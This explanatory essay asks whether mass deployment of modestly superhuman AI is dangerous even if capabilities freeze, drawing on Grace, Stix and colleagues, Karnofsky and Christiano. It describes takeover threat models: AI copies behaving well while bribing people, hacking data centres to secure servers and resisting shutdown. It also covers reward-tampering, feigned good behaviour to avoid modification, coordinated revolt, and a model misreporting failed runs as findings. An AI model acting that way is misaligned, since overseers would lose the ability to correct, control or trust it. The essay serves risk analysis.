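# Whether widespread deployment of superhuman AI is dangerous in itself

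## What the question asks

Some arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe depend on a machine far more intelligent than any person, able to outwit everybody put together. Others require only AI systems somewhat better than the best human experts, deployed in very large numbers in companies, utilities, police forces and armies. People who make the second kind of argument think the deployment itself is dangerous, and they expect the danger to remain even if AI never got any better.

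Suppose AI runs warehouses, trades bonds, writes most of the world's software, monitors the networks of hospitals and power companies for intruders, and advises commanders in a dozen armies on where to send their brigades. In each job it beats the best human by a modest margin, roughly as the world's top chess player beats the tenth. Then research stalls and nobody ever builds a better model, though anyone who can pay for the computers can run more copies of the old one. The question is whether that world would be dangerous.

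### How capable "superhuman" is

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the most capable humans at the tasks people give it, by a little or a lot, in one field or in many. This is a lower bar than it seems. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses "superhuman" for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". A chess program that beats every grandmaster qualifies, even if it can do nothing else. Superintelligence, at the far end of the same scale, is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

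Nobody knows how far along that scale AI can go. The limit, if there is one, is the capability ceiling, and the interim period is the time from the first broad use of superhuman AI until AI reaches its final level of capability. In the frozen world, the ceiling lies just above the abilities of the best people, so the interim period ends almost as soon as it starts. But the people living there couldn't know that, so they would have to keep planning as if a better model might arrive soon.

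Grace doubts that being modestly smarter than humans would give an AI much power. She compares Alice, a stone-age genius who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from overseas. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge, machines and coordination of the society around him. By the same reasoning, an AI twice as smart as any human wouldn't get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them.

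This is a good argument against the idea that a single, mildly superhuman machine could conquer the world on its own. It is much weaker against the frozen world, because Grace leaves open what many such systems could do together. If power comes mostly from one's place in society, an AI system's power depends on whether people employ it, listen to it or put it in charge of anything. It also depends on how many copies are running. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI no smarter than people could still defeat them by numbers.

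### What counts as deployment

Widespread deployment is the use of many copies of AI across many sectors, with real authority and access to act. An office that asks a chatbot to tidy its memos has also deployed AI, but this poses little danger. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, offer terms for explaining why in their work on loss of control over AI. Researchers disagree about which abilities would make a system capable of causing loss of control, so Stix and colleagues looked at what surrounds the system instead.

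A system's deployment context is the job it does together with the place where it does it. A model that transcribes an army's archives and a model that works in the same army's targeting system share an environment, but only the targeting model is in a high-stakes context. Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as an email account, an internet connection, or the ability to run code or open cloud accounts. Permissions are the authorisations to use those means. A model may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post there. If it has permission but no connection to the site, the permission has no effect until somebody supplies one.

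A program that patrols a hospital's network does security work in a context where people die if the machines stop. Its affordances might include a connection to every device in the building, and its permissions might range from emailing the night manager to disconnecting whatever looks infected. With only the first permission it is an adviser, but with the second it is an agent in the full sense, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions. Stix and colleagues don't treat the number of copies as a separate part of their framework, but it has to be one for widespread deployment. The hospital next door can help after a bad disconnection in one hospital, but it may be unable to if the same thing happens in four thousand hospitals on one night.

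They call a context high-stakes if malfunctions there would do severe damage and if complexity or lack of time makes those malfunctions likely to spread before anyone can step in. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards. By their definition, the frozen world's military advisers are a high-stakes use, while most of its warehouses are an ordinary business risk.

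### Three meanings of "in itself"

"Dangerous in itself" can mean dangerous without any further growth in capability. The hospital model could become more dangerous this way even if its capabilities stayed fixed. In the first year, it emails a human about suspicious machines. By the third year, the hospital lets it disconnect machines without asking, because night staff look expensive and the model has nearly always been right. Thousands of other hospitals have bought the same product. The worst it can do has grown from an unread email to closed wards across a country.

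Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, have a way of writing the problem down. Let C_AI(t) stand for the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

They say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute it. An optimist about the frozen world could argue that the gap shrinks if C_AI stands still while inspectors, engineers and courts keep learning. But "consequential" covers more than skill, so C_AI can rise even if nobody trains another model, because a model with new permissions can do more that matters. Stix and colleagues make the related point that how close a system comes to the limit of its abilities depends partly on its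 affordances. Whether C_AI rises faster than inspectors, engineers and courts learn is an empirical question.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' contexts, affordances and permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. After that, they argue, most paths lead to trouble, since something will eventually go wrong. How likely that is depends on whether the yearly risk stays constant. At a constant 1 percent, the chance of getting through a century without a system-wide failure is about 37 percent, and it keeps falling after that. In aviation the risk fell because engineers studied the crashes, and a world with frozen models would give engineers unusually good conditions for doing the same.

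"Dangerous in itself" can also mean dangerous even without misaligned goals. Much writing on AI risk is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from pure malfunction, where a system stops working as intended though its goals are fine. Their example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was so rare that the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not handle it properly. When users asked what it referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute". If forty power companies used the same model in their control rooms, and a software update gave some sensor a label that the model handled just as badly, all forty would misread their grids in the same minute. This would be a correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a cause, and it could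 happen without any system having misaligned goals.

The distinction between the two kinds of fault is less clear than this suggests. A system that learned a slightly wrong objective can look identical to one that breaks on odd inputs until somebody examines their internals. Still, the example shows that some danger would remain even if developers always succeeded in giving AI the right goals.

"In itself" can also mean dangerous without malicious users. Grace gives an example while setting out the case she goes on to criticise. A company's owners, meaning no harm, give an advanced AI the sole objective of maximising revenue, a goal that shareholders would approve of. The AI might serve the company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

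The three meanings give different answers in the reverse case, where a president who means to cancel the next election commands police robots that never malfunction and obey every lawful-looking order. The danger would depend on the president's bad intentions, but not on smarter or misaligned AI, so the deployment is dangerous in itself on two of the readings but not the third. The case also falls outside the account of Stix and colleagues, who hold that loss of control is implausible unless something malfunctions. Sienicki and Sienicki give a broader account, which treats harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as routes to catastrophe in their own right, alongside misalignment. They warn against combining these routes because the safeguards differ.

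A danger that needs only one malicious person is more or less built into an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because there will always be malicious people. This is much less true of a weapon that a dozen generals control. The danger from open-weight models depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is how many resources a successful attack takes compared with preventing it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's hope that good AI police would overpower the bad AI in effect assumes that this balance favors defense.

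### Dangerous compared with what

Some dangers can hurt many people and then end. Stix and colleagues call these "bounded" loss of control, in which the damage is severe but people can contain it with great difficulty. They reserve "strict" loss of control for human extinction. The forty misread power grids would count as bounded if the damage were large enough. Two other outcomes are worse than bounded loss of control but leave people alive. In a takeover, AI systems seize control that humans cannot regain. Disempowerment is the broader term for any lasting loss of human influence over the future. It can happen suddenly or gradually, through many decisions to rely on AI that each seem sensible.

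A blackout causes permanent harm only through further steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist on an argument for each. The harm has to spread, attempts to intervene have to fail, and then recovery has to fail. People live in many places and conditions, and some of them adapt. Gradual disempowerment requires a different step. People who hand over authority may keep the power to take it back, so the argument has to show how they would lose that power. Showing that the frozen world could produce terrible accidents is therefore important, but it falls well short of showing that it could end human control.

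A thing can also be dangerous and still be the best option available. Suppose the hospital program wrongly shuts down a ward once every ten years, while hospitals with human guards lose a ward to criminals every year. The program is dangerous, but removing it would lead to more deaths. Grace makes a similar argument about goals. A future run by an AI whose values differ a bit from yours may be no worse than the one you should expect if other humans run it. The AI's values therefore need to be close enough to yours, and nobody knows how close that is.

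Whether deploying a superhuman AI seems acceptable depends heavily on what one compares it with. The alternative is usually the same model with fewer permissions, the same model two years later, or a rival's model, and seldom a world without AI. A minister who compares full deployment with a rival's deployment will approve things that look reckless to an engineer who compares it with deployment under tighter permissions, even though both may have estimated the risk correctly.

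### How much of this exists in late 2026

Parts of the frozen world already exist. OpenAI's employees give their models real research tasks, and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, uses a model for much of its basic chart-making. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes getting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a games console with no public instructions, and to draft a business from the agendas of 201 local governments. Agents are usually measured by their time horizon. METR, the nonprofit behind the measure, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon rose early in 2026 from about five hours to about twelve,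 with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. METR then built a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

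The tasks behind METR's chart are mostly tidy, with answers a computer can check. Ordinary work is messier, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the chart is misleading. At 80 percent reliability, he put the time horizon at around 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine for Google's. Estimates based on METR's chart at the same reliability were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

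One superhuman ability is speed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Mathematics is the most striking example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, that model scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and helped solve problems that had long been open. Grace noted in 2022 that mathematics is unusual because an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician can solve problems that no human can, and so surpasses all of humanity at once. AI is probably superhuman at computer security too. The same model got full marks on ExploitBench, a security test, but a perfect score can't show whether it is better than the best human hackers, or by how much.

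Models lag behind people on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap is closing. Faisal notes that the best model's evaluation designs were rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model's designs were clearly below it.

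*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own work and found that the two leading models met 65 percent of the standard for employees. One of them set up an experiment so badly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also missed the employee standard. Mollick had a similar experience when he asked a model for a website about a famous literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model fixed it within minutes after he complained, but it had not identified the problem by itself.

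Writing code and patrolling networks are the jobs in the frozen world closest to what models do well now. Advising commanders seems the furthest off, because no computer can check whether a war plan is right or wrong. An army could still give that job to a model that is good but not superhuman.

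## Does the danger depend on how capable AI can become?

In the best-known argument for an AI catastrophe, AI becomes good enough to do AI research, improves itself until it is far beyond any human, and then defeats humanity with abilities that nobody can match. This argument depends very little on what models can do today, but it requires a high ceiling on AI capability. If the ceiling is low, anyone who still thinks AI could defeat humanity has to explain how it would do so with roughly human abilities.

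### The argument that needs a high ceiling

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential version of the argument that AI will far surpass humans. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review it and its critics in *Artificial Intelligence*. Chalmers uses "AI" for machines at human level, "AI+" for machines smarter than most humans, and "AI++" for machines far beyond human level. He argues that AI will come, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that. He makes each claim on the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

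He expects AI because evolution produced human intelligence, so nothing in principle stops engineers from producing it too. Getting to AI+ takes a method that keeps yielding smarter systems as people develop it. Getting to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If I(t) is the intelligence available at time t, and C(t) is the ability to design intelligent systems, then

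C(t) = a × I(t),

where a is a positive constant.

Suppose each AI system builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After fifty rounds, intelligence has grown about 117-fold. But if the percentage gain halves each round, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Self-improvement can therefore lead to superintelligence or stall slightly above the starting level, depending on how the gains change from round to round.

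In his 2014 version of the argument, Nick Bostrom compares the effort going into improving AI, weighted by its quality, with how hard AI is to improve. He expects the effort to grow quickly and the difficulty to stay level or fall. After a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from AI itself, so every improvement speeds up the next. The resulting system could run sophisticated misinformation campaigns, profit from the stock market and invent new weapons, and it would probably gain power if it sought it.

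Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the version of the argument now common in San Francisco. A company builds an AI researcher as good as its best staff, runs millions of copies of it, and uses their discoveries to train smarter ones. Even this version begins with many AI workers at about human level.

### Reasons to expect a low ceiling or slow gains

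Chalmers himself raised the possibility of diminishing returns, where intelligence keeps helping with design but by less each time. According to Bales and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks Chalmers gives too little reason to believe in proportionality, and he expects the rapid growth of recent decades to level off. Bales and colleagues add a more basic worry, that one system can be 1.1 times as intelligent as another only if intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. If we can only rank systems by intelligence, the equation above has no meaning.

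They also think the thesis is less outlandish than it looks. The improvements could take years of trial and error, and could come indirectly, with one system giving human engineers an idea for another. The thesis also only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

Progress could also slow because inputs run short. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why this may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. If they started with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that they could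 grow only as fast as the whole industry, which was already approaching a trillion dollars a year in investment. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling that investment every year. This is a reason to expect slower gains around the end of the decade, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling, since researchers can keep improving models on a fixed supply of chips.

The need for real-world experiments imposes a different limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress on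 new drugs and economic policies, where AI would have to learn from experiments on people and societies wouldn't allow those experiments to multiply freely.

Some tasks may also have little "headroom", Grace's term for room to do better. Nobody can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and a brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as good. Chaos limits prediction, so AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck accounts for most of the remaining error in these tasks, and people are already close to the limit. Tests in which AI persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity don't refute their prediction about persuasion, since people often give to charity anyway.

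These limits would block many of the schemes people imagine for a superintelligence. A plan that depends on foreseeing how a hundred governments will react would fail for the same reason that human plans do. But Grace points out that success in a contest depends only on being better than your opponent, so a small advantage can matter a great deal. Even if AI were too limited to discover new physics in an afternoon, it could still win most contests, including those in trading, hacking and war.

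### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky set out the main alternative in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He agrees that a vastly superior mind could beat us, but he doesn't think the danger depends on one. He asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building human-level AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks these systems could win, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

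He begins with a single system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes, using figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, that such a system arrives around 2036. His argument then relies on the fact that developing a model costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows that users don't have to spend again. When training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies of the system.

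The arithmetic is short. Computer scientists count basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 of them, and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. Therefore

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power that trained the system could run 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

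This workforce could then grow. Copies with the skills of well-paid engineers and traders could earn money to rent more computers, and they could look for ways to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky expects billions of copies might follow, with their own economy at least as large as the human one.

Karnofsky also assumes that AIs would coordinate with one another. People often reply to stories about AI takeover that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will keep the others in check. He answers that this doesn't help if the AIs side with one another against humans. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people.

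The AIs would also have to survive being switched off, which Karnofsky discusses in a long appendix. If everyone could see the threat, armies could destroy the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore behave well most of the time, as people in an unhappy country do before a revolution, while trying to secure a headquarters. They might pay or threaten people to buy property and servers for them. They might find security holes in a company's data centre and pretend to be doing the company's work. If they already operated a country's drones, they could defend some territory or strike a deal with its government. From a safe headquarters, they could keep recruiting people, making weapons and taking control of other computers.

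Keeping AI scarce wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. If only a few copies existed, one that escaped would face little competition for server space and could hack or rent enough machines to multiply. But it would have to be much more capable than a widely deployed AI, because it would need to find the security holes by itself. With wide deployment, people have already supplied the copies and much of the access.

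Bales and colleagues distinguish supercapability, which is having far greater abilities than humans at tasks useful for gaining power, from supernumerosity, which is having an enormous population. They also list a third way for AI to gain power, in which people hand it over because the systems are useful. A low limit on AI capability rules out supercapability but not the other two.

### The calculation with recent figures

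Karnofsky's method gives a much smaller number of AI copies today. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, 1/2,000 of what he assumed. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026. If each copy still took 10^14 operations per second, Grok 4's training computation would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, and the 2026 figure would be enough for about 410,000. Either number is comparable to the workforce of a big company and too few to overpower humanity.

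But two other things have changed. Running a model is cheaper than Karnofsky assumed, and companies have built huge fleets of chips just to serve their customers, so the copies no longer have to wait for a training run to finish. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated how much human work one such fleet could do. They estimated that OpenAI ran its models on computing power equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. From that and usage figures, they estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

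Two methods were used to convert tokens into an equivalent number of workers. The first is based on how fast people think, which is about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job, so the second method is based on how many tokens a model uses per task. On METR tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, the same 19 trillion tokens would equal between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

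Scaling this up to the whole world takes several assumptions:

- A superhuman model costs as much to run as GPT-5 did in 2025.
- It can do whole jobs, whereas GPT-5 could do only some of the tasks in them.
- Every AI chip working at the end of 2025 runs this model. Epoch AI estimates the total at 16 million H100-equivalents, if chips take three months to go from sale to use.
- All the chips run as efficiently as OpenAI's, and they have enough memory and electricity.

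Since 16 million is about 33 times 480,000, the result is roughly 230 million workers. The table compares this with the results if running a copy takes a fixed amount of compute, using Karnofsky's 2022 figure and one common estimate for the human brain. In those two rows, a worker is a copy that runs day and night.

| Assumed cost of one worker | OpenAI's chips for running models | All working AI chips, end of 2025 |
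|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed for a human workday | 7 million | 230 million |
| 10^14 operations per second | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10^15 operations per second | 100,000 | 4 million |

The top figure is close to Karnofsky's 300 million partly by luck. Scaling up the whole 90 percent interval gives a range of 13 million to 10 billion. The assumption about how much computing power the model needs is also generous, since a model that can do every part of a job may need to reason for much longer than GPT-5. If it needed ten times the computing power, the top figure would fall to 23 million.

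No single developer could have run that many either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had stopped all research and training to run AI workers, it could have run about 25 million. That is about twelve times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tenth or less of what Karnofsky expected a single developer to have. The five leading developers together could have run about 90 million.

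But AI could become far more numerous even if it never became more capable than it is now. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and another tripling in 2026 would bring the total to the equivalent of about 700 million workers. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and part from smaller, better models, so one can't simply multiply it by the growth in chips. If research stalled, some of the savings would stall too.

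### From numbers to power

A large workforce isn't automatically a powerful one. A shipyard that gained a million engineers wouldn't have more ships within a week, because someone would have to divide up the work and the yard would still need steel, test runs and permits. Software and trading could absorb extra workers much faster, and most of Karnofsky's examples come from those fields. Building military equipment is more like building ships, so his AIs would probably need longer to turn money into military strength than they needed to earn it.

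His scenario also leaves out most of world politics. In it, a company develops the AI and sells its labour in a world that otherwise resembles 2022. If governments believed a rival was about to get hundreds of millions of skilled workers, they might seize chips, sabotage data centres or put the research under military command. Much of the hardware might then go to drones and surveillance, leaving less for commercial research. This makes the growth from millions of copies to billions less certain.

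A military race could also make a takeover easier. A government that fears attack will put its AI in a hardened site with its own power supply and armed guards, and will connect it to weapons. People would then be building for the AIs the kind of site that, in Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have to acquire through bribery or fraud.

Grace objects that AI systems working for a company don't usually receive wages, so the proceeds go to their owners. The facts so far support this. Epoch AI reports that five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. In November 2026 it put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. AI's earnings help pay for more AI, as Karnofsky predicted, but people sign the contracts and can stop signing them. To get money of their own, the AIs Karnofsky describes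 would have to steal or do business through human allies. But as long as they behaved well, their owners would keep buying hardware for them.

She also doubts anyone has shown how much thinking a takeover requires. AI systems whose combined thinking slightly exceeded John von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. A population of 230 million falls between the two, and nobody knows where the threshold is. How much of that population works towards taking power also matters, because a copy contributes nothing to a revolt while it is busy with other work, such as someone's tax return.

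### The comparison with corporations

Grace objects that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply equally well to corporations. A large company pursues goals and can do things that no individual could. Its goals differ from humanity's, it seeks power, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the right objectives. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken over the world and ruined it. They cause real harm, but most people don't expect them to end human control.

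Grace considers possible replies, such as that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the original argument should then mention these differences, since they must be what makes AI more dangerous than a corporation.

The important difference for Karnofsky's argument seems to be that corporations have human staff. A chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government would need thousands of employees to cooperate, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. A corporation also can't double its staff by copying them, and it needs the rest of society to supply its workers and customers. As a company replaces its staff with AI, it gradually loses these restraints. A firm with ten thousand people and a million AI workers is a much less reassuring example than today's firms.

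The comparison with companies gives more reason to doubt that AIs would coordinate. Companies share an interest in lower taxes and weaker regulators, and sometimes lobby together for both. But they also sue each other, poach each other's customers, and readily report competitors to the authorities. Karnofsky's argument requires AIs to behave quite differently, and their being numerous and goal-directed doesn't show that they would.

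### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole discussion of how intelligent AI can become. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace in her example of the stone-age genius, they attribute human power more to knowledge and tools than to brains. They split the worry about AI into two claims, that growing capability gives AI more power and that growing power leads to a loss of control.

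Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capability to keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on AI hitting a low limit. They want to keep power away from capable systems. People who worry about superintelligence mostly think this is hopeless, and try instead to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. They think this is feasible because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people using AI. They also expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work.

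Karnofsky notes in passing that if AI systems acted together against people, the ones people were using for help might be among them. A security team with an AI assistant may be a match for a hostile AI, but if the assistant is another copy of that AI, the team is worse off than it would be with no assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison therefore holds only if people can rely on their own AI tools.

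They also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified systems and needs separate treatment. This is a large omission for the question of widespread deployment, because armies deliberately give their systems power, and even a targeting system limited to the access it needs to work would still have access to weapons.

The distinction between capability and power supports a good part of Karnofsky's case. If power depends more on access and authority than on intelligence, a low ceiling on capability doesn't limit how powerful AI can become. The limit is how much people delegate to it. Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful that people will limit delegation, because they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. That is a reasonable expectation for systems that fail often and visibly, but the owners of a system that performed well for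 ten years would have no commercial reason to limit what they delegate to it.

### What a low ceiling would leave standing

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the objection that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. They reply that a system can become highly consequential through a specialised skill, wide deployment, or a role that important institutions depend on. They write a system's effective power as

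P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η),

where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for its autonomy, r for its resources, d for the authority people have delegated to it, k for its coordination with other systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They don't specify F, so nobody can calculate P. But the formula makes it easy to see what a low ceiling would do. It would cap c and leave everything else free to grow.

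They accept that this doesn't show that moderately capable AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Showing that would still take the step-by-step argument they ask of any such claim. Karnofsky offers one, which runs from the first copies of an AI to a protected headquarters and then to military superiority. Some of its steps hold up less well than others if AI can only become moderately capable.

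Even if AI's capabilities have a low ceiling, AI could be copied just as easily, because it is software. The estimates of how many copies could run would also still hold, with the enormous uncertainty shown in the table, because they depend more on chips and electricity than on intelligence. The argument about growth in resources would be weaker. AI could still earn money for its owners, but there may be few discoveries left that would let more copies run on the same chips, and factories take years to build. New superweapons also look doubtful, since they require experiments that additional AIs could speed up only so much, but the weapons that AI already operates don't depend on such discoveries.

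How easily people can shut down an AI depends on how they have deployed it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an off switch works when people can notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. If hospitals and power companies have dismissed the staff who could run things by hand, stopping the machines safely is the first of these conditions to fail. A government might know exactly which data centres to close and still hesitate for days because closing them would cut off the water supply, and the AIs would benefit from that delay even if they were no cleverer than the government.

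Karnofsky's argument depends on a great many AI systems having bad goals and acting on them together. It doesn't require people with bad intentions, although a dictator who commanded all the copies would have the same advantage in numbers. Karnofsky assumes the AIs share a hostility to humans and leaves the reasons for it to later essays, so he shows what they could do if they turned on humans together without establishing that they would. If most of the copies kept serving their owners, or fought each other over different aims, 230 million AI workers would be much more like Grace's corporations than like an invading army.

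## Whether many AI systems would fail together

The large population of AI workers that Karnofsky imagined could defeat humanity only if much of it turned on people at about the same time, which he assumed it would. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead a team at OpenAI, has tried to explain how this could happen even when different people built the systems, own them and use them for different jobs.

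### Christiano's argument

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) described the route to catastrophe he finds most likely. In this scenario, companies and governments deploy AI almost everywhere before anything bad happens. AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres. They write most code, make most trades and handle complicated lawsuits, and they would fight a war if one broke out. People who still work in these fields rely on AI to tell them what is going on and what to do.

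People then stop understanding the fields that matter most, because the AI systems in each field have processed far more data than any specialist and think faster. Today an engineer has to understand a business fairly well before putting AI into it, but AI could take over that job too. Christiano doesn't think this lack of understanding is bad in itself. He has no idea how an Amazon warehouse works but trusts that somebody does, though in the world he describes there may be nobody who does.

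The less people understand a field, the more they have to judge AI by results. A manager who can't follow a system's reasoning about a supply chain can still try its plan and see whether the goods arrive. Developers therefore train systems to take whatever actions lead to outcomes that people rate highly. This training rewards good work, but also anything else that makes an outcome look good to the people measuring it.

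AI also does most of the monitoring for AI misbehavior, most of the law enforcement and most of any fighting, because decisions happen too fast for people to review and each side in a conflict tries to confuse the other. Safety then depends on these systems not all failing at once. Christiano thinks that if all of them wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed.

His optimistic futures also pass through this stage, and they too include good AI keeping bad AI in check. In those futures, people don't enter the stage until they are confident that the systems wouldn't try to take over, either because experiments have shown the worry to be mistaken or because researchers have fixed the problem. He and an optimist could agree that AI will end up with this much power and disagree only about how much evidence people need before they hand it over. In early 2023, he thought people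 would probably be fine even if every system built with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, turned on them at once.

Christiano describes two ways training could give an AI a motive to take over. A system trained to get high ratings might learn that controlling the ratings works better than earning them. If people catch it doing this on a small scale and penalise it, it could learn to behave, or it could learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people would detect. He doesn't know which is more likely. Training could also produce a system with some arbitrary goal, which behaves well so that its developers won't change it. He calls these outcomes plausible, with chances in the tens of percent.

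An AI system with bad goals would achieve little by acting alone, because other systems would stop it or report it. Christiano compares this to a revolt, in which potential rebels stay quiet while they expect to lose, but each has a reason to join once they expect the others to. AI systems with bad goals could therefore behave well for years and then all start misbehaving in the same week, even though their goals had not changed.

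Suppose a takeover succeeds if 40 percent of AI systems take part, and every system would join a takeover it expected to succeed. A world where none of them rebels is then stable, because a lone rebel would fail, but a world where all of them rebel is stable too. If a war tied up most of the people who could respond, the share needed might drop to 5 percent, and a breakdown in one country could then change what all the other systems expect.

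This part of the argument depends on a lot going wrong. The systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a failed revolt, and they might do better by exposing the plotters. Most of the world's generals could attempt a coup tomorrow, and hardly any do. But a mass revolt can happen without a plan. When central authority in China broke down after 1916, military commanders across the country became warlords without any general agreement, because each could see that nobody was left to stop him.

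### The two stories from 2019

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a post from March 2019, had already described how such a world might end. In the first of its two stories, nothing visibly breaks. Trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning makes it much more effective. Neither helps much with goals that nobody can measure. A police department wants less crime but can only count reported crime. An automated department could lower that number by preventing burglaries or by discouraging victims from reporting them.

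When people notice the difference, they improve the measure, and for a while this works. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they hand the corrections to AI as well, which also pursues something measurable. Profits rise and citizens say they feel safe. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

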